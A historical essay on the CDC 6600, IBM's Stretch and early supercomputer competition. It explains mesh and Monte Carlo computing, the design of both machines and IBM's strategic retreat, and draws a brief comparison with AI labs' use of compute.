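# The CDC 6600, IBM and the AI compute race: what earlier supercomputer competition shows about small teams and large organisations

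## Who built and bought the fastest computers in the 1950s

In a memo on 28 August 1963, Thomas J. Watson Jr., chairman of International Business Machines (IBM), asked how IBM had lost its lead to Control Data Corporation. A laboratory there of "34 people, including the janitor" had designed a faster computer, the CDC 6600. Writers now cite the memo as proof that a small team can beat a large organisation. It is unclear whether this also holds for today's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, given how much money and machinery their work takes.

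The CDC 6600 was the fastest computer in the world from 1964 until 1969, when Control Data overtook it with another of its own machines, according to the Computer History Museum's online exhibit *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*. It was a supercomputer, built mainly for scientific calculation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, defines supercomputers as the fastest arithmetic processors that the technology of the day permits. The term therefore doesn't refer to a fixed speed, and a modern phone is much faster than any supercomputer of 1960.

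### What the machines were for

Nuclear weapons created much of the demand for fast computers. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed to predict how a plutonium core would behave when explosives compressed it. Women with mechanical desk calculators did the early calculations before the laboratory brought in punched-card machines from IBM. The first implosion calculation on those machines took three months. After the physicist Richard Feynman refined the process, a calculation took less than three weeks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020). The ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army to calculate artillery tables, could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours.

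MacKenzie identifies mesh computation and Monte Carlo modelling as the heavy computing work in weapons design. In a mesh computation, the physicist divides the bomb into small cells, calculates the pressure, temperature and motion of the material in each one, then moves time forward by a tiny step and repeats the calculation. Smaller cells make the results more accurate but require much more arithmetic. Halving their width in a two-dimensional mesh quadruples the number of cells, and because the time steps usually have to be halved too, the total work grows about eightfold.

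Monte Carlo modelling estimates results by random sampling. Stanislaw Ulam, a scientist at Los Alamos, thought of it in 1946 while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness. Instead of deriving the odds of winning, he could lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins. A program can simulate neutrons the same way, following thousands of them and picking at random, with the right probabilities, whether each one scatters, escapes or splits an atom. Halving the statistical error takes four times as many neutrons, so weapons designers could always use a faster computer.

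Other branches of government also had large calculations to do. The US Navy wanted computers for codebreaking, and meteorologists used the ENIAC to develop and test models for short-range weather forecasts.

### How engineers measure speed, and what an AI laboratory does with it

Cycle time is the length of one tick of a processor's clock. The CDC 6600 had a cycle time of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so its clock ticked ten million times a second. A computer's speed also depends on how many ticks each operation takes and how many operations it carries out at once. Scientific users therefore measure speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. These are arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A computer with a 100-nanosecond cycle that needed ten ticks for every multiplication, and did them one at a time, would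 reach a million FLOPS, or one megaFLOPS. Los Alamos had machines in the gigaflop range (billions) by 1990, the teraflop range (trillions) in 1999 and the petaflop range (quadrillions) in 2008. Some histories quote instructions per second, which also counts steps that do no arithmetic, such as moving a number from one place to another. The museum's figure of three million for the CDC 6600 counts instructions, so it is not directly comparable with a FLOPS figure.

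In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. These models are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. To train one, engineers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and change the values slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of that work is floating-point multiplication and addition. People usually describe a training run by its total number of operations as well as by the rate, because a run has a beginning and an end. Chips that sustain a quintillion (10^18) floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) for ten days perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

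A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains models among the most capable of their time. It uses compute for experiments, failed runs and answering users, as well as for the final training run, which produces the released model. Like Los Alamos, a buyer in the 1950s market, such a lab can use an almost unlimited amount of computation and gets much of its hardware from other companies. It also resembles Control Data, a builder, because its business depends on designing a product at the limit of what anyone can build.

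### A market with few customers

Around 1950 most manufacturers doubted that many organisations would ever need a computer. *Historical Narrative: The 1950s* (1980), by the economists Mancke, Fisher and McKie, lists the buyers the industry thought plausible: the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the Weather Bureau, the Census Bureau, defence contractors (especially aircraft makers) and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the weapons laboratories. The three wrote as expert witnesses for IBM in an antitrust case, so they had a reason to stress how uncertain the business was and how many rivals IBM faced. But they worked from sworn testimony and company documents, and early sales support their account. Remington Rand, a maker of typewriters and office equipment, at first planned to build six of its UNIVAC computers. The first five went to the Census Bureau, the Air Force, the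 Army, the Navy and the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Livermore ordered its machine before the laboratory officially opened in 1952, according to *60 Years of Computing at Lawrence Livermore National Lab* (2015). No private company installed a UNIVAC for work unrelated to government until 1954.

Los Alamos at first built its own computers. Its MANIAC, completed in 1952, did up to 10,000 operations a second and slightly outperformed the IBM 701, IBM's first commercial computer. But the IBM 704 was more capable and more reliable than the MANIAC's successor, the MANIAC II. By the mid-1950s development had become so expensive that leasing or buying a computer was better value than building one, and Los Alamos built no more. From then on Los Alamos and Livermore influenced the fastest machines mainly as customers and sponsors. MacKenzie concludes that they had a great deal of influence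 on what people mean by a supercomputer, but much less on how engineers designed one.

### IBM and Remington Rand

IBM came to computers from punched cards. Businesses kept records as holes in cards, and IBM leased them the machines that sorted, added up and printed from the cards. *History of Computer Communications* estimates that IBM had about 90 per cent of the office machinery market. Its US revenue was about $180 million in 1949. In 1955, Time's *The Brain Builders* forecast that IBM would gross $500 million that year.

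The Justice Department sued IBM in 1952 for monopolising tabulating machines, and they settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that IBM accepted without a trial. The decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1956), required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. For ten years, IBM also had to let customers end a lease after the first year with at most three months' notice. IBM therefore stood to lose rental income whenever customers found a better machine or expected one soon.

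IBM had been slow to take up electronic computers. After the Korean War began in 1950, Cuthbert Hurd and James Birkenstock of IBM spent many days at the Pentagon and with defence contractors, asking how the company could help. Hurd became convinced that these defence customers needed a general-purpose computer. Senior managers in engineering and sales objected that there might be no demand, and that the project would take research money away from punched-card equipment. Watson, then a rising executive under his father, backed the computer, which became the 701.

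Remington Rand was ahead by then. It had bought two small pioneering firms, one founded by the designers of the ENIAC and the other Engineering Research Associates of St Paul, Minnesota. People even called IBM's early computers "IBM's UNIVACs". But in 1955, by Time's count, Remington Rand had 26 large UNIVACs in place and orders for eleven more, while IBM had orders for 129 large computers. American Heritage's *1950s International Business Machines* (2025) credits IBM's salesmen and customer support, and says its machines were not the most advanced. A large company had started late and overtaken the pioneers within about four years, which counts against any general rule that small firms win. But most of these customers wanted reliable payroll and accounting, and few needed the fastest machine in existence.

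In 1955 the Livermore laboratory chose Remington Rand over IBM to build the LARC (Livermore Advanced Research Computer). It asked the company to make a leap in components and get as much computing power as possible. The price was $3.5 million. The company later offered the same computer to others for $7 million, and Sidney Fernbach of Livermore explained the difference as the discount a customer can expect for ordering the first of a kind. IBM responded to the loss by offering Los Alamos a faster computer, the IBM 7030, known as Stretch.

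Remington Rand merged with the Sperry Corporation that same year to form Sperry Rand. The LARC reached Livermore about 27 months late. Cole's *The Remington Rand Univac LARC* dates the delivery to March 1960 and describes four main cabinets, each about twenty feet long, in a building the laboratory put up just to house them. The LARC was the fastest computer in the world for about a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern*, and Sperry Rand built only one more.

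J. Presper Eckert, a designer of the ENIAC who had joined the company with his firm, testified that in 1956 and 1957 managers had to choose between a late LARC and a late UNIVAC II, a commercial computer that was in trouble. They moved engineers off the LARC. Sperry Rand told the Atomic Energy Commission that the LARC was late because components fell short of its requirements, engineers had underestimated its complexity, and a recession and heavy losses on the project had led to budget cuts. The two explanations are compatible. Sperry Rand had far more engineers and money than a start-up, but the LARC project was not guaranteed its share of either.

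### Control Data and the 1604

Engineering Research Associates was founded in 1946 to keep a wartime Navy group together. Its founders, among them William Norris, had worked on communications and codes during the war, and the government indicated that it would consider giving them contracts if they found private capital. John Parker, who had made wartime gliders, put up much of the money, and the firm moved into his old plant in St Paul. Its first computer came out of a secret Navy contract called Task 13, and the firm named the commercial version the 1101, which is thirteen in binary. Seymour Cray, a young engineer from the University of Minnesota, joined in 1950 and made his name with design work on the faster 1103.

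By the time Remington Rand bought it in 1952, the firm had about 500 employees and was short of capital. Lundstrom (1987), in *A Few Good Men from Univac*, a memoir by an engineer who started there in 1955, remembers sparrows in the roof, aisles full of equipment and engineers "in a high state of enthusiasm". He also remembers dismal relations between St Paul and the company's Philadelphia branch. He once drove to Philadelphia for a training course and learned on arrival that it would not start until after Christmas. Lundstrom is a partisan witness who believes that one outstanding designer usually makes the difference between a good product and a mediocre one, and that managers waste such people.

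Norris left Sperry Rand in 1957 and founded Control Data in Minneapolis with a few partners, most of them former colleagues. They raised about $600,000, less than a thousandth of IBM's revenue the year before, as reported by American Heritage. Norris put in $70,000 himself. The founders expected to live on consulting and government research until they had an idea for a product. Cray soon followed, and he began designing the CDC 1604 in a Minneapolis warehouse when the company had only twelve employees.

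The 1604 used transistors, whereas earlier large computers had used vacuum tubes. Norris later called it the first large transistorised computer to be announced, although the electronics firm Philco made a similar claim about its own machine. Control Data had a one-tenth-scale prototype running by April 1958, and the Navy provided development money that June. The first customer received a 1604, priced at just under $1 million, in January 1960, a month after IBM delivered its transistorised 7090.

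Control Data kept its own work small by leaving much of it to suppliers and customers. It bought tape units from Ampex, card readers from IBM and paper-tape readers from the British firm Ferranti. It sold mainly to government laboratories and to companies doing military, space and nuclear work, and Norris said that these customers wrote most of their own software. They cared less about customer support, IBM's great strength, so a company with hardly any support staff could compete for them on speed and price. But Control Data's 1604 soon faced strong competition from IBM's 7090, and then from the cheaper 7040 and 7044.

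Control Data grew from about 250 employees in June 1958, after it had bought a local instrument maker, to more than 1,000 by March 1961. In a speech that year to financial analysts in Minnesota, Norris, who had shares to promote, argued that engineers' inventiveness mattered more than their number: "Not how many, it's who." He also said that government paid for about 70 per cent of the basic research in the United States, and that a small company could draw on the results as easily as a large one. He told the analysts that Control Data was working on a computer many times more powerful than either its own 1604 or IBM's 7090. That computer became the CDC 6600.

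## Stretch and IBM's retreat from supercomputers, 1956 to 1962

IBM was working on a supercomputer before Control Data existed. In October 1954 Stephen Dunwell, a product planner at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, wrote that IBM had to take "a giant step" in computing, according to *History of Computing #2* in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. He wanted to build with transistors, which were smaller, faster and more reliable than vacuum tubes. When Livermore chose Remington Rand the following spring, IBM took an improved proposal to Los Alamos.

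IBM offered a computer at least a hundred times as fast as existing machines, measured against the IBM 704, its most powerful commercial computer at the time. Dunwell later testified that IBM had picked a hundred as a round number, without knowing whether the machine would be somewhat above or below it. The two sides completed the contract in November 1956, for delivery in May 1960. The computer scientist Mark Smotherman, in *IBM Stretch (7030)*, puts the contract's value at $4.3 million. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM remembered $3.5 million, in testimony that *Historical Narrative: The 1950s* draws on.

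IBM was going to lose money on the first machine at either price. It expected to spend $15 million on engineering and $4.5 million on building it. Senior managers objected. Hurd answered that Los Alamos would not pay much more than its sister laboratory was paying for the LARC, and that IBM could sell between 20 and 30 machines. Company policy increased the projected loss, because IBM charged the cost of developing a new technology to the product that needed it, and so charged Stretch for much of the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. The National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, paid for some of the early work on components and ordered a special version known as Harvest.

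### How the designers hoped to reach a hundred

Erich Bloch, the project's engineering manager, told a conference in 1959 that faster devices and circuits would give roughly a tenfold gain, and the machine's organisation another tenfold. Yasaki (1982) recounts this in *Fastest in Its Time*, an article for the trade magazine Datamation.

Faster circuits alone could not give Stretch the speed IBM wanted, because memory had not kept up. The 704's processor and memory both had a cycle time of 12 microseconds (millionths of a second). For Stretch, IBM planned a processor cycle of 100 nanoseconds, 120 times shorter, but a memory cycle of two microseconds, only six times shorter. A processor that did one thing at a time would have spent most of its time waiting for memory.

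Stretch's designers overlapped the work on successive instructions. Most earlier computers fetched an instruction, fetched the number it needed and did the arithmetic before going on to the next instruction. Stretch had a separate unit that read ahead in the program, worked out where in memory each number was and requested it early. The instruction then waited in one of four "lookahead" slots until its number arrived and the arithmetic unit was free. On the finished machine, a memory cycle took about 2.1 microseconds and a multiplication 2.7. In a long string of multiplications that each needed one number from memory, doing these steps in turn would have taken about 4.8 microseconds per multiplication. With the memory reads overlapped, the arithmetic unit could finish one every 2.7 microseconds. The designers also split the memory into banks, so that one bank could start a read while another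 was still busy. Up to eleven instructions could be in progress at once.

Lookahead worked badly at branches, the instructions that send a program one way or the other depending on an earlier result. The lookahead unit often reached a branch before that result existed. On the first two machines, it then began work on the instructions directly after the branch. If the program went the other way, the processor had to discard that work and restore the old values. Stretch did floating-point arithmetic ten times as fast as the IBM 7090, but it took five times as long as the 7090 to handle a branch that went the unexpected way.

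### Why Stretch fell short

The processor's clocks had cycle times of 300 to 600 nanoseconds instead of 100. Harwood Kolsky, a Los Alamos physicist who joined IBM in 1957 to work on Stretch, told Yasaki that the transistors themselves switched about as fast as IBM had predicted. The processor was 30 feet long, and signals lost time on the long wires between its cabinets. The arithmetic unit needed 1.5 microseconds for a floating-point addition, which limited it to about two-thirds of a megaFLOPS.

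The design had also grown too complicated. A joint committee of IBM engineers and Los Alamos mathematicians planned the machine, and as their arguments grew more heated in the autumn of 1957, they settled most of them by including both proposals. Kolsky, who described this in a 1961 analysis that Smotherman quotes, added that nobody could work out how much each feature would add to the machine's cost or reduce its speed. He and a colleague, John Cocke, wrote a program to simulate Stretch on a 704, but they first used it in November 1957, a month before the committee declared the design complete. By early 1959, when engineers laid out the detailed circuits and saw how complicated they were, it was too late to start again.

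Frederick Brooks, a young designer on Stretch, said the team had a chance to try everything it could dream up, and added, "And we did." The project had about 180 staff in late 1957 and about 300 in 1959, so it was not short of engineers. A smaller team might have turned down more features, but slow wiring would have held it back too.

Some engineers knew early that Stretch's expected speed was falling. In November 1958 Kolsky reported that estimates had dropped by a factor of two to three over the previous year or two. Bloch had dismissed similar concerns that autumn and called the design "an optimum one". In July 1959 IBM was still telling readers of its company magazine that Stretch would be about a hundred times faster than the most advanced computer then working.

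The estimates below come from Smotherman, Yasaki and Kolsky's *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)*. Smotherman gives the 7090 as eight times as fast as the 704, so all the estimates can be compared on one scale.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Speed compared with the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | IBM, in its proposal to Los Alamos | at least 100 times |
| 1960 | IBM's product planners, when they set the price | about 64 times (8 times a 7090) |
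| February to March 1961 | IBM and Livermore, after tests | about 32 to 40 times (4 to 5 times a 7090) |
| May 1961 | Adams Associates, in an appraisal | about 35 times on many problems, from 5 to over 100 on others |
| 1982 | Jack Worlton of Los Alamos, looking back | at most 25 times |

IBM shipped the first Stretch to Los Alamos on 16 April 1961, about a year late, but it was the fastest computer in the world until 1964. It ran for an average of 17 hours between failures, which was very good for the time. Kolsky reported after a users' meeting in July that the people working with it at Los Alamos were "almost uniformly happy". But T. C. Chen, another IBM engineer, wrote that the room "fell deathly silent" at the first users' meeting after Los Alamos scientists rated Stretch at only twice the speed of a 7090. Chen thought the scientists had relied on programming tricks that backfired on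 the new design.

### The price cut and the loss

IBM had priced Livermore's machine at $13.5 million. It now cut the price to $7.78 million for customers who were already negotiating, and withdrew Stretch from sale to anyone else. The new price was roughly in proportion to the machine's measured speed. It was about 58 per cent of the old price, and 58 per cent of the promised eight times the speed of a 7090 is 4.6 times, within the range that IBM and Livermore measured. Bob Evans, who then ran systems development at Poughkeepsie, recalled a speed of 5.5 times a 7090 and a price of $8.8 million in his memoir, *The Genesis of the Mainframe*. A price in proportion to that speed, however, would have been about $9.3 million.

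IBM built nine Stretch machines. Seven went to Los Alamos, Livermore, the British nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston, the US Weather Bureau, a Navy weapons laboratory, the MITRE Corporation (which did defence research) and the French atomic energy commission. The National Security Agency got the eighth, Harvest, and IBM kept the ninth.

Estimates of IBM's loss on Stretch range from $20 million, in a report that Yasaki cites, to about $75 million, in Evans's memoir. A document from the antitrust trial gives $40.7 million. The estimates differ partly because other machines used Stretch's parts, and there was no obvious way to divide the costs among them. Joseph Smagorinsky, who directed a government weather-research laboratory, testified that IBM's complaint that it lost money on Stretch was "a downright lie" once one counted what the company had gained elsewhere.

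### What IBM reused

IBM began work on the 7090 in June 1958, after the Air Force asked for computers for a missile-warning system. Its engineers adapted the design of the 709, the last of IBM's large scientific computers to use vacuum tubes, to use Stretch's circuits and memories. Most of the components in the first 7090s came from the parts IBM was collecting for the first Stretch, and IBM also moved engineers from Stretch to the 7090. The Air Force had its first 7090s by the end of 1959, sixteen months before Los Alamos had its Stretch.

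The 7090 made Stretch look worse. Customers could run their old 709 programs on a 7090 unchanged, but had to do a good deal of reprogramming to take advantage of Stretch's speed. Adams Associates thought Stretch might have won "unqualified acclaim" without competition from the 7090.

IBM learned to manufacture Stretch's circuit cards largely by machine, and also used them in its 7070 and 7080 business computers. Evans thought that these computers and the 7090 together had far more than repaid the investment in Stretch. His own career was in IBM's ordinary product lines, so he had no particular reason to flatter the project.

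System/360, the family of compatible computers that IBM announced in 1964, drew on Stretch's ideas more than its parts. Two of its main designers, Brooks and Gerrit Blaauw, had worked on Stretch. It adopted Stretch's eight-bit byte (a unit that holds one character), its circuits that stop one program from overwriting another's memory, its general way to interrupt a program when something urgent happens, and its standard connection for tape drives and printers. The day after the announcement, Dunwell wrote to Watson that the new family was "in many respects the image of Stretch". He was defending his own record, but Kolsky also called System/360 a cleaned-up version of Stretch, and the shared features support both descriptions.

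IBM's designers also learned from Stretch what to leave out. The Model 91, the fast System/360 computer of the mid-1960s, did not execute instructions beyond a branch whose outcome was not yet known. IBM's large computers did not return to doing this until the mid-1980s.

### Watson's criticism and the inquiry

In April 1960 Watson had told shareholders that computers like Stretch would do more computations per dollar than any other system in the world, and IBM's sales division then took out full-page newspaper advertisements. On 9 May 1961 he had to explain the shortfall at a computer conference in Los Angeles. He said IBM was proud of Stretch and "sorry it didn't end up stretching further". At a press conference there, he said IBM would accept no orders after 15 May and would take "a good, fat loss". He also said that enough orders at the new price of $7.78 million could put the company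 out of business. If he meant that literally, each machine cost more than that to build, well above IBM's original estimate of $4.5 million for the first one.

These words are fairly mild, but Kolsky (1999), in *Recollections*, writes that Watson blasted the engineers and "effectively shut down all supercomputer development in IBM for at least three years". That summer IBM moved Dunwell to a staff post in its research division, which probably had as much effect as the speech. According to Smotherman, Watson was angry that nobody had properly told him about the performance problems. His anger had some basis, given what Kolsky had reported in 1958.

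Kolsky also writes that Watson's remarks led to an internal inquiry. But his own 14-page defence of the project, *Stretch investigation* (1961), is dated 8 May, the day before the speech, so IBM was probably already looking into what had gone wrong. He sent it to Emanuel Piore, IBM's chief scientist, who thanked him on 17 May in a short memorandum, *STRETCH* (1961), and told him not to be alarmed about the two men reviewing the project. Piore wrote that the aim was to understand the mistakes and avoid repeating them, not to blame "any single individual". Dunwell's transfer is unlikely to have reassured the other engineers.

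In 1966 Watson made Dunwell an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical honour, and publicly apologised to him. In his 1990 memoir, *Father, Son & Co.*, Watson wrote that making an example of Stretch had been "a grievous mistake". The engineers had taken him to mean "No more of those big machines around here".

### What survived

IBM continued to consider building supercomputers. Its researchers had begun studying a successor to Stretch in January 1961, and that July Livermore's scientists said they wanted a machine 10 to 20 times as fast as Stretch by 1963. Vincent Learson, who ran IBM's computer business, heard that Livermore was inviting bids. Evans advised against bidding, and Learson asked Piore for a ten-year plan instead. *IBM Advanced Computing Systems*, Smotherman's timeline based partly on Kolsky's notes, dates the resulting recommendations to late August.

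Piore's committee proposed two projects. Project X was to produce a computer ten times as fast as Stretch, and in October IBM assigned it to the division that developed its large machines. The research division was to study the technology for a machine a hundred times as fast as Stretch. Piore explained in November that the first phase of this work would "definitely not be recognizable as a machine development program", because the researchers would study components and organisation before they specified a computer. The research later became Project Y. Both projects eventually became part of IBM's response to Control Data.

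In 1962 IBM dropped its other plans for a successor as "too expensive", and Kolsky describes Project X as the only active project left. His remark about a complete shutdown is therefore too strong. The difference mattered little to customers, though, because in April 1962 IBM's planners expected to announce Project X in late 1965 and deliver the first machine in 1967, four years after Livermore wanted one.

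### Was the retreat a mistake?

Kolsky thought IBM's retreat was a mistake. He writes that the weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency "really set the pace for computer development" in those years, and that by 1963 they could see IBM was no longer in the race. IBM stood to lose more than sales. Stretch had brought it transistor circuits, new manufacturing methods and young engineers such as Brooks, many of whom joined because they wanted to work on the biggest computer in the world. If the most ambitious machine funds technology that the rest of the company then uses, its own profit or loss is a poor measure of its value. Kolsky was not neutral, since he had helped design Stretch and had recommended a successor within days of Watson's speech. But Watson's regret and Evans's view of the 7000 series support parts of his argument.

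The argument for the retreat is that IBM needed its engineers for other work. Evans counted seven families of IBM computers between 1952 and 1962 that could not run one another's programs. IBM was spending most of its development money on its many different processors, which left little for software or for equipment such as printers and disk drives. In May 1961, the month of Watson's speech, Evans cancelled Poughkeepsie's planned next generation of computers because the models were not compatible with one another. Work on what became System/360 began in June. It needed the same few people as a new supercomputer, and in August Gene Amdahl, Elaine Boehm and Cocke moved to it from the early studies for Project X.

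The markets also differed greatly in size. IBM had forecast sales of 5,000 for the 1401, a small business computer it announced in 1959, with rents starting at $2,475 a month. Even at the lowest rent, that many machines would bring in about $150 million a year. Eight Stretches at the reduced price would have brought in a one-time total of $62 million. IBM was still doing well just below the top of the market, where the 7090 was the leading scientific computer. In 1961 no competitor was selling anything faster than Stretch.

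Given what IBM knew in 1961, it was reasonable to move its best designers to a compatible family of computers and to refuse further orders for a machine that lost money. Watson's regret doesn't contradict this, because he regretted making an example of the project and the message the engineers took from it. Smotherman and Spicer (2010), in *IBM's Single-Processor Supercomputer Efforts*, note that Watson also came to see IBM's contest with Control Data as like General Motors competing with Ferrari to build a sports car. The weak point in IBM's plan was the timetable. IBM had kept a project going at the top of the market but had nothing to offer the laboratories for five years, and in July 1962 Control Data was reported to be negotiating a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission.

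## How the CDC 6600 was designed, and by whom, 1960 to 1965

By July 1962 Control Data's engineers had spent two years on the new computer. *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600* (Thornton, 1964) dates the start of the project to the summer of 1960. James Thornton had worked on the 1604 with Seymour Cray, and his writings are the most direct account of how the 6600 worked.

Cray wanted a computer fifty times as fast as the 1604. Control Data's managers were more interested in a successor for business customers, which other engineers at the company later built as the 3600. Reportedly, when managers asked Cray for a five-year plan and a one-year plan, he answered that he would build the largest computer in the world in five years and be a fifth of the way there in one.

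Faster parts alone could not supply the whole gain. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Reminiscences of computer architecture and computer design at Control Data Corporation* (1975), a recorded discussion among eighteen engineers, gives the 1604's memory cycle as 6.4 microseconds. The 6600's memory, with a cycle of one microsecond, was only about six times as fast. IBM had met the same difficulty with Stretch. By 1960, Thornton wrote, the two main approaches to any advanced computer were "brute force circuit performance" and parallel operation, in which the machine does several things at once. Control Data used both.

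### Silicon transistors

A computer does arithmetic by passing signals through chains of switches, so its cycle time depends on how quickly one switch can change. The 1604's switches were germanium transistors. Cray's engineers tried better germanium transistors but could not get them to run much faster. Silicon transistors tolerated more heat, but manufacturers had failed for years to make good fast ones. Thornton (1970), in *Design of a Computer*, credits the planar process with solving this problem. The process uses a series of photographic masks to form the parts of each transistor in the flat surface of a silicon wafer. Fairchild Semiconductor in California was just bringing such transistors to market.

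In his 1964 paper Thornton called the transistors' arrival a "most important and fortunate event" and mentioned that they had "survived early difficulties". A circuit built from them switched in about five nanoseconds, so a signal could pass through at most about twenty circuits in a row during a 100-nanosecond cycle, and fewer once it had to travel along wires. Thelen, who worked for Control Data from 1966 to 1972, says on his web page *Control Data Corporation, CDC-6600 & 7600* that Cray funded research on the transistor. If that is right, the timing owed less to luck than Thornton suggests.

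### Shorter wires and more heat

The next obstacle was the time signals took to travel through wires. In *Considerations in Computer Design*, a brochure Control Data published in 1963, Thornton explained that no wiring carries a signal faster than about three-quarters of the speed of light, or roughly nine inches per nanosecond. A typical computer of the time already lost more than a tenth of its time to this delay, and that share would grow as circuits got faster, because the limit on signal speed was fixed.

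Most manufacturers built their computers from a few dozen types of standard circuit card. The cards were easy to make and rearrange, because the wiring behind them determined what the machine did, but they needed a great deal of wire. Control Data's engineers instead designed denser modules for particular jobs. Each module held about 50 transistors in a block two and a half inches square and less than an inch thick, with resistors packed like stacked firewood between two facing printed circuit boards. No wire inside a module was longer than about three inches.

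Custom modules made the machine harder to design and to change. A factory could start making standard cards while engineers were still working out the wiring, but it had to wait for the finished design before making custom modules. Thornton said in the brochure that "flexibility has got to go".

The engineers put the modules in a cabinet shaped like an X and cut all the cables between its sections to ten feet. A signal took about 25 nanoseconds, a quarter of a cycle, to travel between modules in different sections. Long wires were one reason Stretch had not reached the same 100-nanosecond cycle.

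Dense packing concentrates heat. Gordon Bell, who designed computers at a rival firm, Digital Equipment, notes from Thornton's figures that the 6600 made five times as many logical decisions per cubic foot as the 1604, using half the power for each. It therefore produced about two and a half times as much heat in the same space, which seemed to rule out air cooling. Heat passed from each module through its metal cover plate into bars that also served as shelves. Copper tubes inside the bars carried Freon, a refrigerant. The engineers kept the bars no colder than 60°F, and customers had to control the room's humidity so that water did not condense on the equipment.

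### Ten units working at once

The central processor had ten sets of circuits, called functional units, each for one kind of work. There was one each for floating-point addition, division, adding whole numbers, shifting digits, logical operations and branches, and two each for floating-point multiplication and stepping through memory addresses. Because each unit had only one job, the engineers could make it simpler and faster than a general-purpose one. The multiplication unit was so much smaller than they had planned that they had room for two. Thornton expected at least two or three units to be busy at once in a typical program.

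The units took their numbers from registers, small and very fast stores inside the processor, and put their results back there. Eight registers held the numbers themselves, and sixteen more held addresses and counts. Picking one of eight registers took only three binary digits (bits), while picking a location in the main memory took seventeen. Most instructions were therefore 15 bits long, and four of them fitted into one 60-bit word, the amount the machine fetched from memory at a time.

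Like Stretch, the 6600 had a memory split into banks. It had up to 32, and the processor could send a request to a different one every 100 nanoseconds, which kept the registers supplied. The 1604 had already used two banks. The 6600's processor also kept the last few words of instructions in a small store of its own, so it could repeat a short loop without fetching instructions from memory.

In the brochure, Thornton mainly argued for simple instructions. A complicated instruction may save time when a program uses it, but it makes the processor take longer to decode every other instruction. He thought that about half of the hundred or so operations a computer might offer were enough, and that programs could build the rest from them. Stretch's planning committee had favoured complicated instructions.

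### The scoreboard

Overlapping instructions can give wrong results, because a program's meaning depends on their order. If one instruction adds two numbers and the next divides by the sum, the division must not start early and use the register's old value. In the 6600, circuits that the engineers called the scoreboard recorded which units were busy, which registers were awaiting a result, and which unit would supply it. The processor checked this record before sending each instruction to a unit, and could send one every cycle.

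The scoreboard dealt with three kinds of conflict:

- An instruction needs a unit that is busy, or would put its result in a register that is already waiting for another result. The processor holds it back, and every instruction behind it waits too.
- An instruction needs a number that another unit is still calculating, like the division above. The processor sends it to its unit anyway, where it waits for the number. Later instructions can go ahead.
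- An instruction finishes early, and its result would overwrite a number that an earlier, delayed instruction has yet to read. The unit keeps its result until the earlier instruction has read the old number.

Thornton compared this to waiting for a restaurant table, which takes longer for a party of six. IBM's engineers later solved the same problem differently, with Tomasulo's algorithm. Thornton wrote in his book that an "excessive amount of hardware" would have made the scoreboard worthless, but that the scoreboard used less hardware than an average functional unit.

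Stretch predicted which way a program would go at a branch, but the 6600's designers more cautiously had it wait until the direction was clear. A branch took about as long as a multiplication, but the processor never had to restore old values after a wrong prediction.

### Ten small computers for input and output

Ten processors smaller than the central one, which Control Data called peripheral processors, handled all of the 6600's input and output, so the central processor did not have to read cards, print or move data to and from magnetic tape. These tasks take very little arithmetic but a lot of attention from a processor. One peripheral processor always controlled the whole system and decided what the central processor should run next.

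Ten complete processors would have been expensive, so the engineers gave each one its own memory of 4,096 short words but made all ten share a single set of arithmetic circuits. The processors' working data moved round a ring of registers called the "barrel". Every 100 nanoseconds, one processor's data passed through a position called the "slot", where the shared circuits carried out one step of that processor's program. A full turn of the barrel took a microsecond, the time each processor's memory needed to fetch a word, so a processor's next piece of data was ready when its turn came round again. Thornton calculated that the ten processors' traffic interfered with the main memory's work by at most about 2 per cent.

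The 6600's peripheral processors had the same word length and memory size as the 160, an earlier small computer from Control Data. The engineers in the Charles Babbage Institute discussion had heard that Cray stayed home sick one day and came back with the 160's design. One of them, Chuck Hawley, thought that Cray had actually tidied up a small computer built to test the 1604's memory, and given it a memory of 4,000 short words. Around the summer of 1960, as the 6600 project began, Control Data started connecting 160s to 1604s to handle their input and output. The first attempt, in which the two computers shared a tape unit, did not work.

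The engineers had also learned from the 1604, on which software had to save the contents of the registers whenever the machine interrupted one program to run another, and restore them later. The 6600 swapped the contents of all the registers in a single operation.

### A worked example

Suppose a program needs (a × b) + (c × d), and all four numbers are already in registers. A multiplication takes ten cycles and an addition four, so doing the steps one after another takes 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 cycles. The table shows how the 6600 does it instead, following the timing rules in Thornton's book.

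| Step | Processor sends it to a unit in cycle | Unit starts in cycle | Result is ready in cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| c × d | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Add the two products | 3 | 12 | 16 |

The second multiplication starts one cycle after the first, because there are two multiplication units. The addition reaches its unit in cycle 3 and waits there until both products are ready. The whole calculation takes 15 cycles, or 1.5 microseconds instead of 2.4. With only one multiplication unit, the second multiplication would have had to wait for the first to finish, and overlapping would have saved no time.

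The example leaves out memory access. Fetching or storing a number takes eight cycles, so four fetches and a store raise the one-at-a-time total from 24 cycles to 64. The example also assumes that the instructions have already arrived.

Thornton's example includes these delays. It calculates ax² + bx + c, which takes four fetches, three multiplications, two additions and a store. Done one at a time, these operations take 78 cycles. With its units overlapping, the 6600 took 46, so it was 1.7 times as fast.

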